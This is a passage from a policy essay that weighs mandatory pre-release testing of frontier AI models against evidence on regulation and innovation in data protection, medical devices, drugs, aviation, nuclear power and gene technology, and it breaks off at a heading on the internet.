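A poor test can be worth requiring if the harm is big enough. If the test stops only one danger in five, the break-even chance triples to 1.5%, but many people would still pay to reduce a risk of that size. The size of the harm matters more than how many dangers the test stops. Under the House draft of June 2026, $1 billion in property damage counts as catastrophic, and at that level this test would cost more than it saved even if every model were dangerous. A law with such a low threshold for catastrophe therefore needs a cheaper test, or a good chance of preventing something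 much worse.

s should count only the dangers that the requirement itself prevents. If voluntary testing would already stop 50% of dangers and a compulsory test would stop 60%, the law adds only 10 percentage points. With the same added delay and false alarms, the break-even chance rises to about 3%. So opponents are right to ask what a legal requirement adds to tests that companies already run. But a test prevents a danger only if somebody acts on the result, and a company can ignore the result of a voluntary test.

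H depends on whether a release can be reversed. If a developer can shut a model down within a day, H is the damage done in that day and whatever follows from it. If thousands of people have downloaded the model, H includes any damage they might do with it for years. A test can therefore be worth requiring for an open model but not for a closed one with the same abilities.

Nobody has measured p, because no frontier model has yet caused harm on this scale, so there is no record to estimate it from. H is a judgement about events that haven't happened. Nobody knows s or f for real catastrophic dangers, because a missed danger may never come to light and it is hard to prove that a withheld model would have been safe. The costs of delay and of a false alarm are easier to estimate, at least the money that companies and their customers lose when a model is unavailable.

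## What regulation did to innovation in other industries

Nobody knows how often a required test would stop a frontier model from causing a disaster, but economists have measured what rules cost in other industries. Most studies compare firms or products that a rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after the rule takes effect. If investment falls by 30% among the covered firms and by 10% among the rest, economists attribute the 20-point difference to the rule. This method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, and critics usually attack that assumption.

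### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union on 25 May 2018. Firms need people's consent to collect their personal data, and must let them see, correct and erase it. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The law covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage.

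The fall in new apps probably mattered more. Entry dropped by 47.2% after the law took effect, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. Developers apparently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the apps they gave up on included a large share of the future hits. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

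The main weakness of Janßen and colleagues' study is that it had no control group, because the law affected developers all over the world. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. The researchers read this as a sign of how far the law reached, but the apps could also have disappeared for another reason.

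Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that Google's store may have lost apps because Google was removing outdated ones around the time of the law, in its first purge on that scale in ten years. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law. Janßen and colleagues note that the apps that left Google's store had received fewer updates than the ones that stayed. This could be because developers decided compliance was not worth the trouble, but a purge of outdated apps would explain it equally well.

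Google is less likely to have caused the fall in new apps, because entry on Apple's store also fell by about half. The entry figure is therefore more trustworthy than the exit figure. But when Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, only one in eleven reported holding back a finished app because of the law. The survey missed developers who had already quit and apps that nobody started, so it doesn't contradict the larger figure, but it suggests that one half is a high estimate.

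Investors also pulled back after GDPR took effect. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to American deals, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average EU deal shrank by 39.6%. The study had only four months of data from after the change, and the estimated fall in the number of deals was 9% with another statistical method.

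The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found that monthly deals in Europe fell 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. The larger fall among data-reliant ventures is fairly good evidence that GDPR was responsible, since there is no obvious reason a general slump in European investment would have hit them hardest.

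Comparing the EU with the United States can exaggerate the loss, though, because investment that moves from one to the other counts twice. Suppose each has 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and America 110, so European deals have fallen by 18% relative to American ones, even though the total hasn't changed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the later version, they found a similar fall when they compared the EU with the rest of the world outside the United States, so investment moving to America can't be the whole explanation.

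American investors seem to have become warier of Europe. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found a relative fall of 19.2% in funding rounds with American but no European investors in the European industries most exposed to the privacy law. A European start-up that loses its American backer is worse off even if the backer invests outside Europe instead.

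### France's 50-employee threshold

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used records of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007 to see whether these duties discouraged innovation. The share of firms with a patent generally rose with firm size, but dipped just below 50 employees.

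Firms just below the line might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at 20,640 exporting manufacturers. When foreign demand for a firm's products grows, the firm usually patents more. This increase was much smaller at firms with 45 to 49 employees, which suggests they were avoiding growth that would take them over the line.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip in patents appears in the data, but the 5.7% comes from an economic model they fitted to those data. Their sample also started with firms of 10 to 100 employees, so it provides little evidence about how very large firms behave.

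The missing patents were mostly minor ones. The dip is barely visible among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most. Aghion and colleagues explain that a firm gains little from an invention that takes it from 49 employees to 51, because the new duties use up much of the profit. If a firm is going to cross the threshold, it would rather grow well past it.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, which now include ventilator tubing, usually only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices generally have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. These costs come from a survey of 204 mostly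 young companies, so they may not be typical of large manufacturers.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a less strictly regulated class. Rogers compared each type with similar ones that stayed where they were, using three comparison groups. The FDA moved 12 of the types in the study, including soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and submissions of new devices then rose by 140% to more than 300%, depending on the comparison. The number of new firms rose by 600%, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. Small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation most.

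Rogers also found that deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events rose after the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, but not by a statistically significant amount. When the FDA moved lower-risk devices from Class II to Class I, serious events fell, 72% more new firms entered, and the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%.

Surprisingly, less review made devices safer. Rogers's explanation is that FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defence against lawsuits, which they lost when they no longer needed clearance. Two facts fit this explanation well. Most of the improvement came from large firms, which can't escape a big court award by going bankrupt. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices after that defence had already disappeared, safety did not detectably change.

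These results deserve more weight than the GDPR and French ones because Rogers measured harm as well as lost products. They are among the best evidence that approval rules can do more harm than good. But with only 12 device types, the study could easily have missed a real increase in injuries. The estimates have also changed between versions. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) gives the increase in new manufacturers as 1,000%, not 600%.

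More importantly, the FDA chose these devices because their records looked safe, so Rogers's results apply to established products that regulators already thought they understood. Rogers warns that lighter review can raise risk while people are still discovering how a device fails, and calls review before sale a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking devices. The study doesn't cover cases like new frontier models, so it isn't evidence against testing them.

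The contact lens case is better evidence that regulators are slow to relax a rule. The FDA decided internally to move contact lenses to a lighter class, then took about ten years to announce the change. Later work on soft lenses produced a patent worth $930 million and the market-leading Acuvue brand. People who needed contact lenses during the delay had fewer to choose from, and most presumably didn't know why.

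Going first is also expensive. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the companies that followed, or roughly 28 months instead of 21. The delay adds up to at least 7% of the cost of bringing such a device to market.

Approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, so unfamiliar technology doesn't seem to explain why the first device took longer. Approval times fell when the FDA published guidelines on what it wanted to see, which suggests that reviewers were slow partly because nobody had settled which questions to ask. Stern measured the delay but not the injuries that a longer first review may have prevented, so the study doesn't establish that all of the extra time was wasted.

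### Drug approval since 1962

Under a 1938 law, an American drug company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but could generally start selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress replaced this power to block drugs with a licensing system. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The older system had kept thalidomide off the American market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more evidence.

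In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 US law that required companies to prove new drugs worked before selling them. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and he attributed the shortfall to the law. He also looked for benefits, such as less spending on drugs that did not work, and found little. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

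Regulation may not explain the whole decline in new drugs, which began before 1962, perhaps because chemists had used up the easier discoveries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) uses Britain as a comparison. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, something specific to the United States cut it roughly in half, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold decline.

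In 1992, Congress introduced fees and deadlines that, in Abiri's account, made drug reviews much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs approved under the faster system and later withdrawn at no more than 56,000 years. The gain is an economic value converted into years of life, not a count of patients who survived. Withdrawals also reflect only harm that somebody noticed and traced to the drug.

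Drug-review deadlines may have compromised safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, a fixed deadline limits delay partly by making reviewers hurry at the end, which is a concern for any proposal to limit AI reviews to 30 days.

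### Lost products are easier to count than prevented harm

Studies of regulation often measure patents and investment deals because patent offices and investment databases already record them. Nobody records the harms that rules prevented, such as the data a company would have misused or the finger a worker would have lost without a factory safety committee.

| Study | Loss or delay it measured | Harm or protection it measured |
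|---|---|---|
| Janßen and colleagues, apps | Fewer apps and less use of new ones | How many apps asked for sensitive data |
| Jia and colleagues, venture deals | Fewer and smaller deals | None |
| Aghion and colleagues, French firms | Fewer patents | None |
| Stern, first entrants | Longer reviews | None |
| Rogers, medical devices | Fewer patents, devices and firms under strict review | Deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events |
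| Peltzman, the 1962 drug law | Fewer new drugs | Savings from avoiding bad drugs |
| Philipson and colleagues, faster drug reviews | Value of earlier access | Life-years lost to drugs later withdrawn |

Some of the apps that left Google's store after the GDPR took effect count as a success for the law, because its purpose was to reduce the collection of personal data. Of the apps that asked for at least one kind of sensitive data, 29.7% left within a quarter of the law taking effect, compared with 15.6% of the others. Janßen and colleagues also found that the share of new apps asking for sensitive data fell from roughly 50% to 44%, though it had already been falling. Their estimate of a one-third loss to consumers puts no money value on that privacy, so it doesn't show whether the law did more harm than good. Jia and colleagues similarly warn that less investment could leave society better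 off if the companies that never started would have been harmful.

Measuring harm requires enough cases to count. Rogers could look for changes in serious injuries because the FDA's database contains about 9.7 million reports on medical devices. The narrow proposals for testing AI concern events that may happen once in many decades or never. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Over 20 years, the chance of seeing no disaster is 82% with the rule and 67% without it. If one country adopted the rule and another refused it, most likely neither would have a disaster in that time, and the only visible difference between them would be the cost of the rule.

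Statistics of this kind are therefore biased against rules meant to prevent rare catastrophes. That is a reason to discount the conclusion that such a rule "did more harm than good", but the measured harms were real and still count.

### When rules help innovation

Required testing can help a new product sell. Suppose a hospital would gain $1,000 from a new device that works and lose $3,000 from one that fails, and it thinks there is a 30% chance of failure. It would lose $200 on average, so it won't buy. If a required trial keeps the failures off the market, the device is worth $1,000 to the hospital, and the manufacturer can add $100 to the price to pay for the trial and still make the sale.

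Daniel Carpenter and colleagues argued in 2010 that approval rules can build demand and encourage companies to enter a market. Without them, a manufacturer could still run its own trial, but a hospital may not believe the result. How much a legal requirement adds depends on whether buyers would trust a private tester. Frontier models have attracted more than a billion users without one, so ordinary customers don't seem to be holding back. The argument probably applies better to hospitals, banks and governments, which have more to lose from a bad model and may find it hard to evaluate one themselves.

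Stern notes that earlier research on drugs found that early entrants had an advantage in the approval process, the opposite of the device result. Regulators evidently don't always put pioneers at a disadvantage, and how the agency runs its reviews may matter more than who enters first.

Labour rules have also had mixed effects in studies cited by Aghion and colleagues. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian found that stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because employees put more into a risky idea when their employer can't threaten to fire them once it succeeds. Griffith and Macartney found that job protection reduced radical innovation but not minor innovation, the reverse of the French pattern. These results vary too much to justify applying the French 5.7% to some other rule.

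### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR results are the weakest guide to a narrow testing law. They describe a rule that covered millions of products, many from developers with hardly any revenue, in a market where success depended on thousands of people trying things. A testing law like the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's proposal would cover a handful of companies. Anthropic's framework can cover a company with no revenue if it spends $1 billion a year on research. Even if each round of tests cost $75 million, as much as approval for a high-risk medical device, that would be 7.5% of the company's research spending. This would be annoying, but it would not wipe out half of new entrants. The GDPR is a much closer match for a broad law on all uses of AI, and its results are a real warning about such a law.

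Drug and device reviews last far longer than the few weeks that AI proposals allow, but even a short delay can take up a larger share of a product's profitable life if the product ages quickly. If a medical device sells for ten years, the first entrant's extra 7.2 months is 6% of its life. If a frontier model leads the market for six months, a 30-day review takes up 17% of that time. Ball's complaint about short profitable periods is therefore more serious than comparing the lengths of the delays would suggest, at least when rivals don't face the same wait.

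The penalty on first entrants seems likely to carry over to frontier AI. When the first model with a new dangerous ability reaches testers, they will have no agreed way to measure it. They will have to invent the test, argue about the pass mark and perhaps repeat the work while the developer waits. A rival that submits a similar model three months later can use the finished test. This would weaken the incentive to race, which supporters of testing might welcome, but it would also penalise a company for being the first to bring a difficult case to the regulator. Stern's finding about guidelines suggests that testers could easily reduce this delay by publishing what they will look for before anyone submits a model.

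Uncertainty about the rules could also discourage investment in AI. The fall in European venture deals was larger in the first six months after the GDPR took effect, and INFORMS lists unclear standards and differences in enforcement between countries among the likely reasons. Investors can estimate a known expense more easily than the cost of an unclear rule. The voluntary American framework of August 2026 is badly designed in this respect because its thresholds are unpublished. A public statute might discourage less investment, even if its requirements were stricter.

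Thresholds are a smaller worry for companies already far above them. A developer with $5 billion in revenue will not shrink to avoid an audit, but a company approaching $500 million might delay a contract or split off a subsidiary, and one approaching a compute threshold might stop a training run just short of it. The French result also suggests that firms that cross a threshold may prefer to cross it by a long way. If so, a compute threshold could encourage a developer to skip a modest improvement and train a much larger model instead. This would be worse for safety, since testers learn more from a series of small steps than from one big jump. Duties that increase gradually would weaken this incentive.

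Rogers found that devices became safer when manufacturers lost the protection that FDA clearance gave them in court. If passing a required AI test protected a developer from being sued, the developer might become less careful about everything the test left out. This evidence fits Amodei's position in November that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. The large size of the companies involved also favors his position, although no company is large enough to pay for the worst disasters.

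Statistics on how many fewer contact lenses or apps reached the market can't capture the kinds of product that nobody invented. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that rules for a technology still taking shape can push researchers towards methods that regulators already understand. One of their examples is a limit on model size, which could backfire if larger models turn out to be easier to control and interpret. Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve pre-release restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and leave most of the rest to liability.

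Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons or do serious hacking come reasonably close to meeting those conditions, and they don't tell a developer how to build its model. A general duty to prove that a model is safe falls far short of them. Regulators could also copy the FDA's practice of putting unfamiliar products in the strictest class and moving them down as evidence builds up, provided the law sets a deadline for each decision. Without a deadline, a model could wait as long as the contact lenses did and be obsolete by the time regulators decided.

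## Case histories: aviation, nuclear power, gene technology and the internet

Case histories can show why a rule worked or failed, while a count of missing patents or apps reveals little about this. In the AI dispute, opponents of early rules tend to cite nuclear power and the internet, while supporters of testing prefer aviation. Four questions help compare these industries: how early did the rules come, what did they require, what did they cost, and what did they prevent?

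### Aviation

The United States began certifying aircraft in the late 1920s, more than twenty years after the first powered flight. Many people had already died in crashes, so this was not early regulation. Much of the industry wanted the rules because people who were afraid to fly took the train. Flying stayed dangerous for a while. Downer, in a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, counts 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

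The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now approves a new airliner in stages. It first agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply to the design. The manufacturer then tests the parts, analyses how failures could combine and flies test aircraft. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. The factory, each finished plane and the airline that flies it all need separate approvals. If a defect appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

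An aircraft system whose failure could bring down the plane should fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that directly, as Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox*, because one system would have to run for over 114,000 years. Engineers rely on backups instead. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, two of them have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided the failures are independent. Often they aren't, for example because birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

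Even the simplest tests involve guesswork. Testers check that an engine can survive a bird strike by firing dead birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. The pilots' union has argued that planes hit birds at higher speeds, and the FAA has replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the blades.

#### How much of the safety comes from certification

An airline passenger's chance of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Arnold Barnett, who calculated these figures with Jan Reig Torra, suggests that better technology, training and the work of safety agencies all contributed, but the study did not try to separate their effects.

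Design certification can't be the whole explanation. In the countries with the worst records, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as in the safest group, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same certified models. The difference must come largely from maintenance, training, airports and local oversight. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) cites official figures for 1982 to 1991 in which only 12.5% of major accidents with a known cause were attributed to the aircraft's design or systems. That number is ambiguous, though, since design failures would also be rare if certification worked very well.

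Downer himself attributes the safety of airliners to how little their designs change. Regulators look at how earlier planes performed, check that the new one is similar, and assume that it will be about as reliable. Manufacturers learn from each accident and keep the rest of the design stable so that the lesson still applies. Airliners have oval windows because two Comet jets broke up in 1953 and 1954, after pressure tests had failed to reveal that square corners would crack. Airlines got electronic flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades, so military use served as a long limited release.

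Concorde broke with this pattern. It had a new wing shape, unusual alloys and a much higher cruising altitude, but regulators still certified it. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. Airlines as a whole had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. One crash is thin evidence, but Downer thinks regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety and should have refused to approve it.

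This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to certify AI models like airliners, because a new frontier model can differ from the last one far more than a new Boeing does. The problem is worse for tests of safeguards than for tests of dangerous capabilities. A single success is enough to establish that a model can break into a hospital's network, but to establish that its safeguards will hold up against millions of users, testers need to show that they almost never fail. Downer says tests can't support that kind of claim for a new design.

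#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks since the 1920s, mainly because they know the aircraft better than its own staff do. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of these delegates per FAA certification employee rose from about 3 to 11. When Boeing developed an advanced flight computer for the 747-400, the FAA handed over nearly all the certification work because its own people didn't know the system well enough to say how to test it.

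The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Democratic staff on a congressional committee investigated what happened next in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told it.
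- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2015 one of the FAA's delegates at Boeing asked whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. The plane had two such sensors, but Boeing delivered it with MCAS relying on one.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the change.

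The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The United States grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada.

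Auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 Max. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The auditors also found that Boeing's structure did not give the employees who did this delegated work enough independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

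Opponents of required tests can fairly say that official approval gave airlines and passengers false confidence, but the case doesn't support relying on lawsuits and reputation instead. The crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and the prospect of such a loss hadn't led it to design MCAS to use both of the plane's sensors. The approval process was weak because regulators didn't know what to ask the manufacturer's employees, who understood the system. Anthropic's framework, in which the developer tests first and an evaluator reviews its report, could fail in the same way unless the evaluator sees the raw results and hears about every later change to the model.

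Congress reformed certification in December 2020, partly because the crashes had interrupted a long improvement in safety. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that deaths per passenger on US airlines fell by 95% in the twenty years before 2018. The reforms dealt mainly with design, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, points out that the seats next to the hole happened to be empty.

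Certifying an airliner takes hundreds of people several years. Airlines might also have had cheaper and faster planes if manufacturers had been more daring. Nobody has a good estimate of that loss, but most passengers would probably accept it.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is an example of early regulation. Congress required licences for commercial reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American plant opened. A company needed one permit to build a plant and another licence to run it, and regulators could demand changes between the two. Besides meeting fixed limits on radiation, plants had to keep doses as low as was reasonably achievable, with no obvious point at which they had done enough.

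American nuclear plants that opened in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000. Costs were rising well before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, although many people blame that accident and the rules that followed it. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report of a 15 to 20% rise in the year to March 1968. About 6% came from wages and materials, and higher interest and longer schedules also contributed.

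*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A government cost database attributed this to a mixture of new safety rules, designs that changed to meet them, rushed engineering and low morale. These causes are hard to separate, because a new rule can force workers to tear out a finished wall, which also hurts morale.

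The researchers then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to direct interference from safety requirements, such as inspections that slowed the work. Much of the rest came from redesigns and poor management on site. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. They spent 27% of that unproductive time, or about a fifth of the working day, waiting for materials and tools.

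The 30% figure probably understates the role of regulation, since safety was also one reason for the redesigns. But it applies to only one building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4% of a plant's cost. It would be wrong to say that regulation caused either 30% or nearly all of the increase in nuclear costs.

#### Countries where costs rose less

Other countries also had nuclear regulators, and some built reactors more cheaply. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder increases in many places, and falling costs in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, written by one of the same researchers, argues that the evidence for dramatic increases came entirely from the United States.

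Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected strongly in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They argued that the study's data were picked selectively and that it ignored problems with the French figures. They also criticized its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Leaving out interest matters a lot when the complaint is about delay. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion evenly over the construction period at 8% a year. When the plant opens, the company owes about $6.1 billion if construction took 5 years and about $9.2 billion if it took 14, but the overnight cost is the same.

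Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently checked cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are mostly missing. Still, the cost differences between countries look too large for bad data to explain fully, so licensing alone can't explain why American plants were so expensive. France had one state-owned utility that built long series of similar reactors, whereas the United States had dozens of utilities, many designs and rules that changed during construction. But the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four main American designs, so repetition alone didn't lower costs.

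The containment building that safety rules required at Three Mile Island kept most of the radioactive material inside, and the accident has no confirmed deaths. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building. But when a nuclear plant isn't built, a coal plant is often built instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. If excessive rules stopped even a modest share of the plants that would otherwise have replaced coal, they probably caused far more deaths than they prevented. It is uncertain how many plants the rules stopped, because public fear and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged construction.

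The main lesson for AI from this history is the danger of changing requirements after a company has committed its money. A developer can plan for a strict test it knows about before training starts, but a requirement added halfway through a review is much more expensive, especially if the next official adds another.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. No one had fallen ill from this research, and scientists did not yet know whether it could make people ill.

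About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could restart if the precautions matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this principle into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and for riskier work they required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The NIH banned a few experiments outright. The guidelines bound NIH-funded researchers but not private companies, most of which said they would comply.

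Scientists then investigated the risks. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. In a high-security laboratory, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, and the mice did not catch the virus. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed little or no special approval.

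The precautions did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a military laboratory in England to find a sufficiently secure room, where contamination ruined the experiment. Their rivals, working with the new company Genentech, built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines didn't cover synthetic DNA, so the rivals didn't need such a laboratory, and they succeeded first. Human insulin made by bacteria was on sale in the United States by 1983, so it is hard to argue that the rules crippled the industry.

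The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research may have prevented no harm. James Watson, who helped discover DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause in some of the research and later regretted it. But the guidelines probably helped prevent worse rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research for several months, and Congress considered a number of bills in 1977 without passing any. If the NIH had done nothing, one of those bills might have become permanent law, even though the danger turned out to be mostly imaginary.

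Gene technology is probably the best precedent for staged testing, but the conditions were unusually favourable. One agency paid for much of the research, no company's revenue depended on the next experiment, and the NIH could loosen its guidelines without asking Congress. The danger was also small, and if the mice used in the safety tests had died, people would remember the episode as a case for keeping strict rules.

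### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European rules on genetically modified crops began with a similar idea but had the opposite result. A 1990 directive, issued several years before the first such crop went on sale, required approval for each crop before anyone released it into the environment. In the late 1990s, after mad cow disease had greatly reduced trust in food regulators, several governments refused to approve any more. The European Union approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004, and has approved very few for growing since.

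Favourable scientific opinions did not get an insect-resistant maize known as 1507 approved for growing in the EU. An American company applied for permission in 2001, and the European Food Safety Authority repeatedly gave favourable opinions. In 2013 a court ruled that the European Commission had failed to act on the application in time. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize. That was too few to reject it formally, but it still didn't reach farmers' fields.

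Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were missing out on €443 million to €929 million a year in profit by not growing genetically modified crops where they would be useful. That is a noticeable loss, though small for European farming as a whole. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated in 2007 that getting regulatory approval for one new type of modified maize cost roughly $6 million to $15 million. A large seed company can pay that, but a university usually can't, so the rules may have strengthened the big firms that many opponents of the crops disliked.

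The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay had caused the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. The Philippines approved growing the rice in 2021, more than twenty years after its invention, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

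The 1.4 million figure assumes that the rice was available from the early 2000s. A version with much more beta-carotene appeared only in 2005, and field trials years later still gave disappointing yields. The anthropologist Glenn Stone has argued that breeding problems explain much of the delay. Europe did not decide what India or the Philippines grew, although critics say its example made other governments more cautious. The estimate should therefore be read as the loss from not having a working Golden Rice, only part of which regulation caused. Even a tenth of that loss would be terrible, given that nobody could find the harm regulation was meant to prevent.

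So far nobody has found harm from eating genetically modified food. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and saw no sign that food from modified crops was riskier to eat than other food. Growing the crops did cause problems, since heavy use of one weedkiller on resistant crops bred resistant weeds. Europe mostly avoided these weeds, but a rule on weedkillers could have prevented them too.

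### The internet in the 1990s

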